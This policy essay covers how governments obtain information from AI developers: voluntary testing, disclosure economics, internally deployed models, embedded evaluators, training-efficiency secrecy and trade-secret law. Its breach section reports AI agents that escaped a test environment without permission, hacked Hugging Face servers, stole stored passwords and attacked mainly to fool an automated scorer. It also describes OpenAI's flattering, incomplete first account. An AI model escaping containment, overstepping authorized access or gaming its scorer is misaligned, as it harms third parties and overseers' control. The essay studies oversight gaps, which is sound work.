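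### What voluntary access does better

The clearest advantage of voluntary access is speed. BIS took more than ten months to turn Biden's order into a proposed rule, which it never finalized. CAISI can arrange a new test as soon as a company agrees. In July 2025 it found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Combined with a known type of attack, they could have let an intruder control the systems the agent was using. OpenAI wrote that it fixed them within one business day. Under BIS's proposed quarterly reporting, a company could have waited weeks to tell the government about such a problem.

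Cooperation can also go further than a law would require. Companies have voluntarily built special versions of their models, explained how their safeguards worked and spent weeks helping officials to break them, all of which would be difficult to require by regulation. They do so partly because they get something in return. Egan and colleagues describe how Anthropic has worked since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, to assess whether its models could help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic can't do this properly alone because the knowledge it would need is secret.

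Trust is the third and most fragile advantage. Engineers who see testers as colleagues may mention a worrying result that no form would have covered. If every answer could become evidence of a violation, the company's lawyers would want to review each answer first. A mandatory system might therefore produce more reports but fewer useful conversations, although a government can have both. Banks, for example, must file regular reports and also talk to their supervisors often.

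These advantages depend on a company wanting to cooperate, and CAISI's successes all come from companies that did.

### Why would a developer disclose anything?

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller who knows more than the buyers will reveal what it knows. Their models concern ordinary products and company shares, but the reasoning also applies to AI with some changes.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers will voluntarily reveal the quality of their products. Each seller must know its product's quality and be able to prove it at no cost. It can stay silent but can't lie, and buyers know that it knows. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would gain by proving its quality. Buyers would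 then assume that the remaining silent sellers averaged 0.25, so those above 0.25 would speak up too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from speaking. Economists call the process unravelling. If it worked for AI, a government could do without a reporting law by assuming the worst of any company that said nothing.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. The cost can be the expense of preparing the information or the harm from competitors learning it. Suppose that a developer's quality is its safety, that outsiders reward developers they believe to be safe, and that disclosure costs 0.2 on the same scale. Developers then disclose only if their safety is above a threshold, *t*.

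- Silent developers have qualities between 0 and *t*, so outsiders value a silent developer at the average, *t*/2.
- A developer of quality *q* that discloses gets *q* − 0.2.
- A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so *t* − 0.2 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.4.

Only developers above 0.4 disclose. A developer at 0.5 gets 0.3 by disclosing and would get 0.2 by staying silent. A developer at 0.3 would get only 0.1 by disclosing, so it stays silent. Outsiders cannot tell it apart from a developer at 0.05, which also stays silent.

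The threshold in this example is always twice the cost. If the cost rises to 0.3, only developers above 0.6 disclose, and at 0.5 or more none do. This gives the prediction by Egan and colleagues a more exact form: as secrets become more valuable, fewer developers will share, and those that do will be better. The example also suggests that governments can get more developers to disclose by keeping submissions confidential and well protected, which lowers the cost of disclosure.

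In 1985, Ronald Dye found that companies may also stay silent because outsiders may not know whether they have any information to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free, but only half of developers have tested their models, and those that have not cannot prove it. Silence is then less suspicious, because developers with no results are silent too. In the same example, developers that have tested and found a quality below about 0.41 stay silent, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from developers that never ran the test.

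For unreleased models, this problem is probably more serious than cost. Officials can assume the worst about a company that refuses to share its test results only if they know that it has a model and has tested it. Dye's result also suggests why a developer might prefer not to run a test, since it can then truthfully say it has no results.

### When strong results are bad news

In these examples, the developer wants outsiders to think well of its model, as developers usually do when quality means safety or reliability. But governments most want to know about capabilities such as hacking. A model that is very good at hacking may face a delayed launch or limits on who can buy it, and its developer would then prefer officials to think it is weak.

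Now suppose the scale from 0 to 1 measures dangerous capability. Officials restrict a model in proportion to how capable they believe it is, and the restrictions reduce the developer's payoff by an amount equal to that believed capability. Disclosure still reduces the payoff by 0.2. Developers with models weaker than a new threshold, *s*, now have a reason to prove it, while those with stronger models stay silent.

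- Silent developers have capabilities between *s* and 1, so officials assume the average, (*s* + 1)/2, and restrict them accordingly.
- A developer of capability *x* that discloses loses *x* + 0.2.
- At the threshold the losses are equal, so *s* + 0.2 = (*s* + 1)/2, which gives *s* = 0.6.

Only developers below 0.6 disclose. A developer at 0.5 loses 0.7 by disclosing and would lose 0.8 by staying silent. One at 0.9 would lose 1.1 by disclosing, so it stays silent and loses 0.8. Voluntary reporting would therefore give the government accurate information about models that pose little danger and no reports on the most dangerous ones. The officials in the example know which developers are silent and treat them with suspicion, but if they did not know that a model existed, its developer would face no restrictions.

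Real developers have more than one audience. A high score for hacking may worry the NSA, but it also impresses investors, as well as banks that want to find weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic and Google both announced powerful models that they were keeping from the general public, and once a company has told the world about a model, it gains little by hiding it from the government. The theory leaves out that many people at these companies also want officials to know about the risks. Anthropic has gone further than most and is described as favouring mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models. That is also consistent with the theory, because a developer that discloses alone is at a disadvantage to its rivals, and a rule for everyone removes that disadvantage.

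In June 2026, officials restricted the newest models from two of the companies that had cooperated longest with government testers. This probably strengthened developers' incentive to withhold information. It is too early to tell whether developers have shared less as a result, and a company that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

One remedy is to separate the officials who receive information from those who can use it to impose restrictions. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. CAISI once had some of this separation, as a testing body in the Commerce Department with no power to restrict anyone. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards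 for Super Intelligence, had become less separate, as its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

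## What can a developer keep to itself about models it has not released?

CAISI's testing agreements and the June 2026 order both assume that a developer will eventually release its model. If a developer does not plan to release a model, the order's 30 days of government access never start. OpenAI had such a model in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later called it "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release.

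### Why rules tied to release miss internal use

Kwon and Casper trace the problem to the way governments regulate ordinary products. Most of the danger a car poses to the public comes after the carmaker sells it. An AI developer can use a model on its own systems long before selling it, and that use can itself be dangerous.

Internal systems also differ from the ones customers use. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Employees may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, and one model may direct several others with little human supervision. Internal systems can also change more often. Developers update released models in distinct versions because customers want a stable product, but engineers can retrain an internal model on company data or connect it to new tools at any time. If they do so once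 a week, a company that reports every quarter will use about 13 versions between reports.

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act, the California and New York laws and a 2025 bill in Congress, and found three kinds of gap. First, the rules often left unclear which internal uses they covered. Second, they relied on checks at fixed times and seldom specified which changes required a new one. Third, regulators had no reliable way to find out for themselves which internal systems existed. California, for instance, requires summaries of the risks from internal use but not the test data behind them. The starkest gap was in the bill in Congress, which directed evaluators to look for models that scheme or escape human control. Models can do this inside a company as easily as outside, but regulators could enforce the bill only against released models.

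Lawmakers can fix unclear scope by redrafting the rule. Continual changes to models are harder to address, because a duty to report every update would give officials more paperwork than they could handle. The EU's code of practice instead calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, which leaves developers to judge what is material.

### What can stay unknown

A developer can keep a model's existence secret. The public seems to have first heard of OpenAI's prototype when OpenAI admitted that the prototype had helped break into another company, and OpenAI did not name it then. Outsiders who know that a model exists may not know what it can do unless the developer chooses to publish its test results, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

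Governments may also not know how far an unreleased model is ahead of those on sale. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect this gap to grow, because companies may hold back models with dangerous abilities and because AI is speeding up their research. Faster research can widen the gap even if companies release models as promptly as before. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every six months, and a company uses each model for six months before selling it. Its internal model can handle tasks twice as long as the model it sells. If the doubling time falls to three months and the company still waits six, its internal model can handle tasks four times as long. Competition tends to narrow the gap, since a company that holds back a good model loses sales to its rivals.

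Outsiders also may not know which safeguards a company has turned off. In the July test, OpenAI ran its prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general release that month, without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. That was reasonable in a test of hacking ability, but an outsider who saw only the customer version of Sol would have learned little about how it behaved inside OpenAI.

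The share of a company's AI research that its models perform is perhaps the hardest thing for outsiders to judge. Kwon and Casper argue that the public should care about this even if every released model is safe, because a company's internal use of AI today affects which models it can release later, and how soon. Companies publish some figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90 percent of the company's code, and Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with a version of Mythos. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes OpenAI's view that the public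 needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside companies like itself. But each company chooses its own measure, and the share of code that AI writes doesn't show how much of the research it does. Officials therefore can't use these figures to compare two developers or to tell when one has pulled ahead.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a common set of disclosures. They define an internally deployed model as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", which materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. A model that employees use only to draft letters would not count. The tasks they list are AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure.

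| Subject | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models are related to those on sale; their scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of the company's internal AI use that runs on them; where their abilities differ most from those of public models |
| Use | The kinds of task they perform; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
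| Safeguards | Which safeguards apply, such as monitoring or human approval; how the company has tried to defeat them; how the models score on tests for misbehavior and for how easily humans can monitor them |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; its rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behavior it watches for, and its planned response; how it reviews its practices over time; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

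A developer would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Most of the fifteen items would take little work to prepare, and several would fill the gaps that Kwon and Casper found. However, none would require a developer to report how often an internal model has escaped its limits, which is what members of Congress most wanted to know in the summer of 2026.

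### The Hugging Face breach

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It gave them no direct internet access, but the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. According to OpenAI's own investigation, an unreleased prototype was the main driver of the attack.

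Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. On 21 July, OpenAI said its own models were behind the breach.

The dates of what OpenAI's staff and security systems had seen by then came out later, in Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and in a letter to OpenAI from Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas.

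| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices | Nothing |
| 27 June and 5 July | Security systems flag suspicious activity, but the tests continue | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face without OpenAI's knowledge | Nothing |
| 16 July | Nobody has linked the attack to OpenAI's models | Hugging Face announces the breach |
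| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff find evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | The attacker is still unknown |
| 21 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI names its models |
| Early August | The investigation continues | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that the trouble began in May |
| 26 August | OpenAI finishes its report | The public learns that OpenAI missed several warnings |

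OpenAI announced its role within about a day of finding the evidence. It had not done so sooner because it did not know, and no reporting duty can make a company report something it has not noticed. The events of May and June are more troubling for anyone who relies on voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's staff had seen agents go where they should not, no outsider had noticed any harm, and the public heard nothing for more than two months. On 19 July, agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. If Hugging Face had not caught the intruders, OpenAI might never have disclosed the May and June events or the July breach of its own systems, and state law arguably did not require it to report even that breach.

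Developers do sometimes disclose incidents involving unreleased models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that a day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Whether the companies had started looking harder for such incidents or had become more willing to disclose them, outsiders had known less about these incidents than they thought.

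### What officials still did not know

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, The National (2026) could not establish whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies. The FBI declined to comment. According to a news story on Rep. Lieu's website, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure and was monitoring the situation. This shows only that the White House knew about the disclosure, which was already public.

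OpenAI's first account was also incomplete in ways that flattered the company. OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but the alert that led to the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI also described the prototype as a "pre-release model" and did not explain until a week later that it had never planned to release it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) noted at the end of July that OpenAI still had not disclosed when it realised its models were responsible.

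The August report answered that question and revealed the earlier warnings. Casar had written to OpenAI on 10 August, and wrote again on 2 September because he found its reply insufficient. He complained that OpenAI had not released the logs of what its agents did, and that it still had not answered several questions, including:

- how many times its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing;
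- how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its limits, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone;
- how dangerous OpenAI had rated the models under its own safety rules, and when;
- what exact instructions and incentives it had given the agents;
- what happened to the passwords and data they took;
- whether it had told law enforcement or any government agency about the breach.

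On the last point, OpenAI's reply named no agency, although the company had notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI. A US congressman may therefore have known less about the model than EU officials did.

On 10 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details" from its report, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. OpenAI responded that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

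OpenAI had also let two outside groups study the breach: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Casar objected that these "hand-picked investigators" had only six days of supervised access. The period they could study ran from 7 to 13 July according to Forlini, but began on 26 June according to Casar's letter. Both versions exclude the escapes in May and the break-in at OpenAI itself on 19 July.

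### Private evaluators inside the companies

METR had seen unreleased models before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including records of the models' reasoning. That assessment ended on 16 March, ten weeks before OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

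Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests models for deceptive behavior and wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is sound, since pre-release testing can't cover a model that its developer never plans to release.

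Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. In October it announced that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Six of them work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive details.

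OpenAI's program, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, and the research organisations Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, including during internal deployment. Their access has agreed limits, but Apollo may describe these publicly, so readers can at least find out what it could not check. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its staff's task as a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception.

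OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new program fell far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible evaluators.

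Little of this reaches a government directly. Officials can read the published reports, but the evaluators do not appear to have any duty to tell them more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The redactions may also remove the facts that officials most want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and both were among the main subjects of the reports that Biden ordered.

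### Are the reasons for silence good ones?

Developers often say that it is too early to share something. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's first account of the breach was brief because it was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). This caution was reasonable, since METR and Redwood later corrected part of that account. Similarly, test scores for a half-trained model may be out of date within weeks. But OpenAI's prototype was never going to become a finished product, so officials had no finished version to wait for. A model is finished enough for officials to ask about once a company trusts it to write the company's code or run its experiments.

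Security is a better reason for withholding some details. Charnock and colleagues accept that a description of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, get past them. That is a strong argument against publishing how a monitoring system works, but a weak argument against revealing that a model exists or how many times one has escaped.

Developers' main reason for withholding information is commercial secrecy, which is often legitimate. If a company disclosed how it divided its computing power, or which family of models an internal system belonged to, rivals might learn about a new training run long before release and speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell regulators and auditors first and the public after a delay, and that they report trends instead of exact amounts of computing power. This would address most of the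 concern, provided officials can keep the information safe.

Disclosure can also get developers into trouble, a reason for withholding information that they seldom mention. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company that admits how little humans supervise its models may attract regulators' attention, and that confidential reporting cannot remove this risk. Arnold and Llerena likewise warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI drew such scrutiny when Hawley opened his inquiry in response to the report it had chosen to publish. If it had published nothing, he would have had much less to ask about.

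## Can a developer keep its training methods secret from a government?

An official with full access to an unreleased model would still learn little about how the developer made it. The methods are in the company's code and data and in what its employees know. A company may guard these methods even more closely than the model itself, because a rival that learns them can use them in every model it trains afterwards, whereas stealing the weights gives a thief only one model.

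Suppose a developer's cluster needs 100 days to train a given model, and its researchers then find a method that halves the computation required. The same cluster can now train an equally capable model in 50 days, or run for the full 100 days and train a model that would previously have required two such clusters. An official who counts the developer's chips would see no change, while one who counts operations may see the number fall and conclude that the company has slowed down.

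Researchers account for this with effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains it as the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain over an older method. If a company's methods are four times as efficient as those of 2023, a run of 5 × 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10^26. Biden's order set its general threshold at 10^26 actual operations, so it would not have covered this run, even though a company using 2023 methods would have needed twice the threshold to match it.

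### How fast do training methods improve?

Nobody outside the companies knows precisely how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. Epoch AI collected estimates that, including their error bars, range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 2024, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses that figure. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6-fold with the amount of data and model size held fixed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer figure of about 6-fold. The highest of these estimates is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that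 has reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gave a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

These differences compound quickly.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in three years to match a run of 10^26 today |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 2.7-fold | 5 × 10^24 |
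| 6-fold | 5 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 5 × 10^20 |

A cluster just large enough to be reportable under Biden's order could, at its theoretical maximum speed, finish the last of these runs in about five seconds. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the 60-fold rate shouldn't be projected very far. But even at the 2.7-fold rate, developers would within three years need only a twentieth as much computation to reach the same capability, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss their models. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering any such threshold, and that the approach would fail altogether if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

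Companies' secrecy is one reason for the uncertainty. Estimating the rate requires knowing how much computation went into each model, which companies often don't publish. Ho's 2024 method also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of growth as much as nine times slower. None of the estimates that Ho collected fully covers post-training, the refinement of a model after pre-training, because there is too little public data on it. Estimates are very uncertain even for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a 4-fold yearly gain using Llama 2, with a 95 percent interval from no gain to a 10-fold gain.

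### Where the gains come from

According to the 2024 estimate, models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. The separately measured gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the innovations together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold.

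Most of the missing gains seem to depend on scale. The transformer, the design that most language models now use, needed 6.3 times less computation than its predecessor in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to runs of about 10^23 operations, which is in line with the general growth of notable models up to 2023 but well below the largest. At that size, 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Ho finds this plausible but points out that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

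If the result is right, counting chips remains worthwhile, because the most valuable methods do little for anyone without a large cluster. It also means that the two most valuable methods of that decade were never secret, since Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the better balance of model size and training data in 2022. A government could have learned about both by reading the papers. Learning about methods this way became harder in March 2023, when OpenAI, citing competition and safety, left the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4.

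Better data may now contribute more to pretraining progress than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public data sets of each year. In their small training runs, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that carefully filtering data may help large models less. Still, a company's most valuable secret could be its procedure for choosing and cleaning text, and an official who asked only about algorithms might never learn of it.

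### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of its pre-training progress that outsiders had lacked for years. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The model's overall loss is the average over every token in the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a loss of 0.69. At 37 percent the loss would be 0.99, which is about what GPT-3.5 scored, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo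 an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted companies to use loss as a common measure when they agree on limits to the pace of AI development. The figures covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means the probability that a typical OpenAI model gave to the correct token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

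GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so outsiders waited four years for the start of the series. They waited less time to learn that pre-training had sped up, but that delay mattered more. For about nine months, OpenAI could see the acceleration on its own chart, while outsiders had to guess from its products. During those months, the White House wrote its order on early access to models and signed an accord with OpenAI and other companies. No public source shows whether any official had seen the loss figures by then, and OpenAI had no duty to share them.

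A developer's products can reveal little about how it trained them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Customers saw large improvements in that time, but nearly all of them came from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. A government that tested every released model would have seen the improvements without knowing which part of OpenAI's research had produced them.

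### What the figures show about methods

The figures show that something changed in early 2026, but not what. OpenAI may have found better algorithms, collected better data or used more computation. Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation in place of dates, which would help a great deal because a model that reached a lower loss with the same number of operations must have had better methods or data.

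In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that requires no new secret. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for about two years while its researchers kept making ordinary progress. When it solved the problem in about March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once and then quickly train larger models with the computing power it had accumulated. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but says that anyone with a more dramatic explanation should have to rule it out first, which seems fair. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve might not last, and a government that mistook it for a new rate of discovery would overestimate how fast OpenAI's methods were improving.

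Some of the acceleration could also be a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt about this, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about it and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. OpenAI has also changed how it divides text into tokens since GPT-4, which affects the loss if nobody corrects for it.

Loss also doesn't measure anything a company does after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. A secret method that improved only this stage would not change the loss.

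If governments came to rely on loss, companies would have a reason to manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example in which a company trains a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Subtler tricks would be harder to notice, so auditors would need to read the company's training code and data. Officials therefore can't fully check a reported loss without seeing the methods that the company wants to keep secret.

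Larsen and colleagues also point out that if companies agreed not to train models below a certain loss, their researchers could keep finding better methods and save them for later. Testing existing models could not reveal a method that the company had not yet used. Someone could still steal the method, and a company that abandoned the limit could catch up very quickly.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that AI companies rarely share such data. A month earlier, Anthropic had been much less open about its research. It had let METR study how far AI was speeding up its work, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it did this because rivals could use the confidential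 details to speed up their own work. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but government readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Pachocki conceded that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. OpenAI could have avoided most of that disadvantage by giving the figures to an agency in confidence instead of publishing them, provided the agency kept them safe. Trade secret law draws the same distinction, doing little to stop officials from obtaining a secret but much more to stop them from passing it on.

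### Can a company refuse because its methods are trade secrets?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a developer sue anyone who steals a training method, bribes an employee for it, or uses it in breach of a duty to keep it secret. Rivals may still discover the method independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully.

The Act gives a company almost no protection against a government. It does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body. If an agency has a valid power to demand a description of a training method, the company cannot refuse because the method is a trade secret. But the exception gives agencies no new powers, so an official with no legal authority to demand the method can only ask for it.

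Trade secrets also have no absolute privilege in litigation, as the Supreme Court noted in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979). Judges more often order a company to hand over a secret, with limits on who may read it, than let the company withhold it. A company can ask for these limits, and it can contest a subpoena on grounds other than secrecy, such as relevance.

*Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) shows that secrecy gives a company little protection against a regulator. Dow refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspect a chemical plant, so the agency hired a photographer to take pictures of it from an aeroplane. Dow argued that a competitor who did this would have violated trade-secret law. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency by five votes to four, noting that the EPA wanted the photographs to regulate Dow, not to compete with it. Officials can seldom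 observe a training method from outside, however.

An employee can sometimes tell the government about a developer's secret training methods. The 2016 Act protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. For example, an engineer who believes that a developer broke the law by lying to CAISI about how it trained a model could describe the method in confidence to a federal investigator without breaking trade-secret law.

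The Act does not protect an engineer who thinks a new method is dangerous but has no reason to suspect that anyone broke the law. It does not forbid the company to fire that engineer, although other laws may. Where the law requires little of developers, their employees have few violations to report.

### What happens once officials have the secret?

A developer's better objection is that the government might disclose the secret. Several laws address this, besides the confidentiality rule in the Defense Production Act. The broadest is the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905), which makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information they learn through their work, unless the law authorises disclosure. An offender faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be dismissed.

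The Act does not stop officials from using what they learn, for instance to tighten export controls. It also applies only to federal employees and a few other people. Few officials can read the code for a large training run, so an agency might hire outside experts, whom it would probably have to bind to secrecy by contract.

Public-records law is a more obvious route for leaks because anyone, including a rival, can use it. Under the Freedom of Information Act, a person can ask a federal agency for almost any record, but an exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. From 1974, courts generally held that information a company had to submit was confidential only if its release would probably either cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

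The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store in the country received in food stamps, and the stores' trade association fought the request and won. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information given without that assurance would also be confidential.

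A training method would pass this test easily if the agency had promised to keep it private, as BIS did in its proposed rule. The outcome is less certain if an engineer mentions the method to a government tester in conversation without such a promise. A developer can avoid this problem by getting a written assurance first. Three justices in *Argus Leader* would have required some genuine harm from disclosure. Their concern applies to AI because, under the majority's rule, an agency can withhold a company's test results about a dangerous model even if releasing them would do the company no commercial damage.

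The exemption lets an agency withhold a company's secrets, and the Trade Secrets Act usually requires it to. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 1987 that the Act covers at least everything within the exemption. A company that learns an agency is about to release its information can ask a court to block the release, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979).

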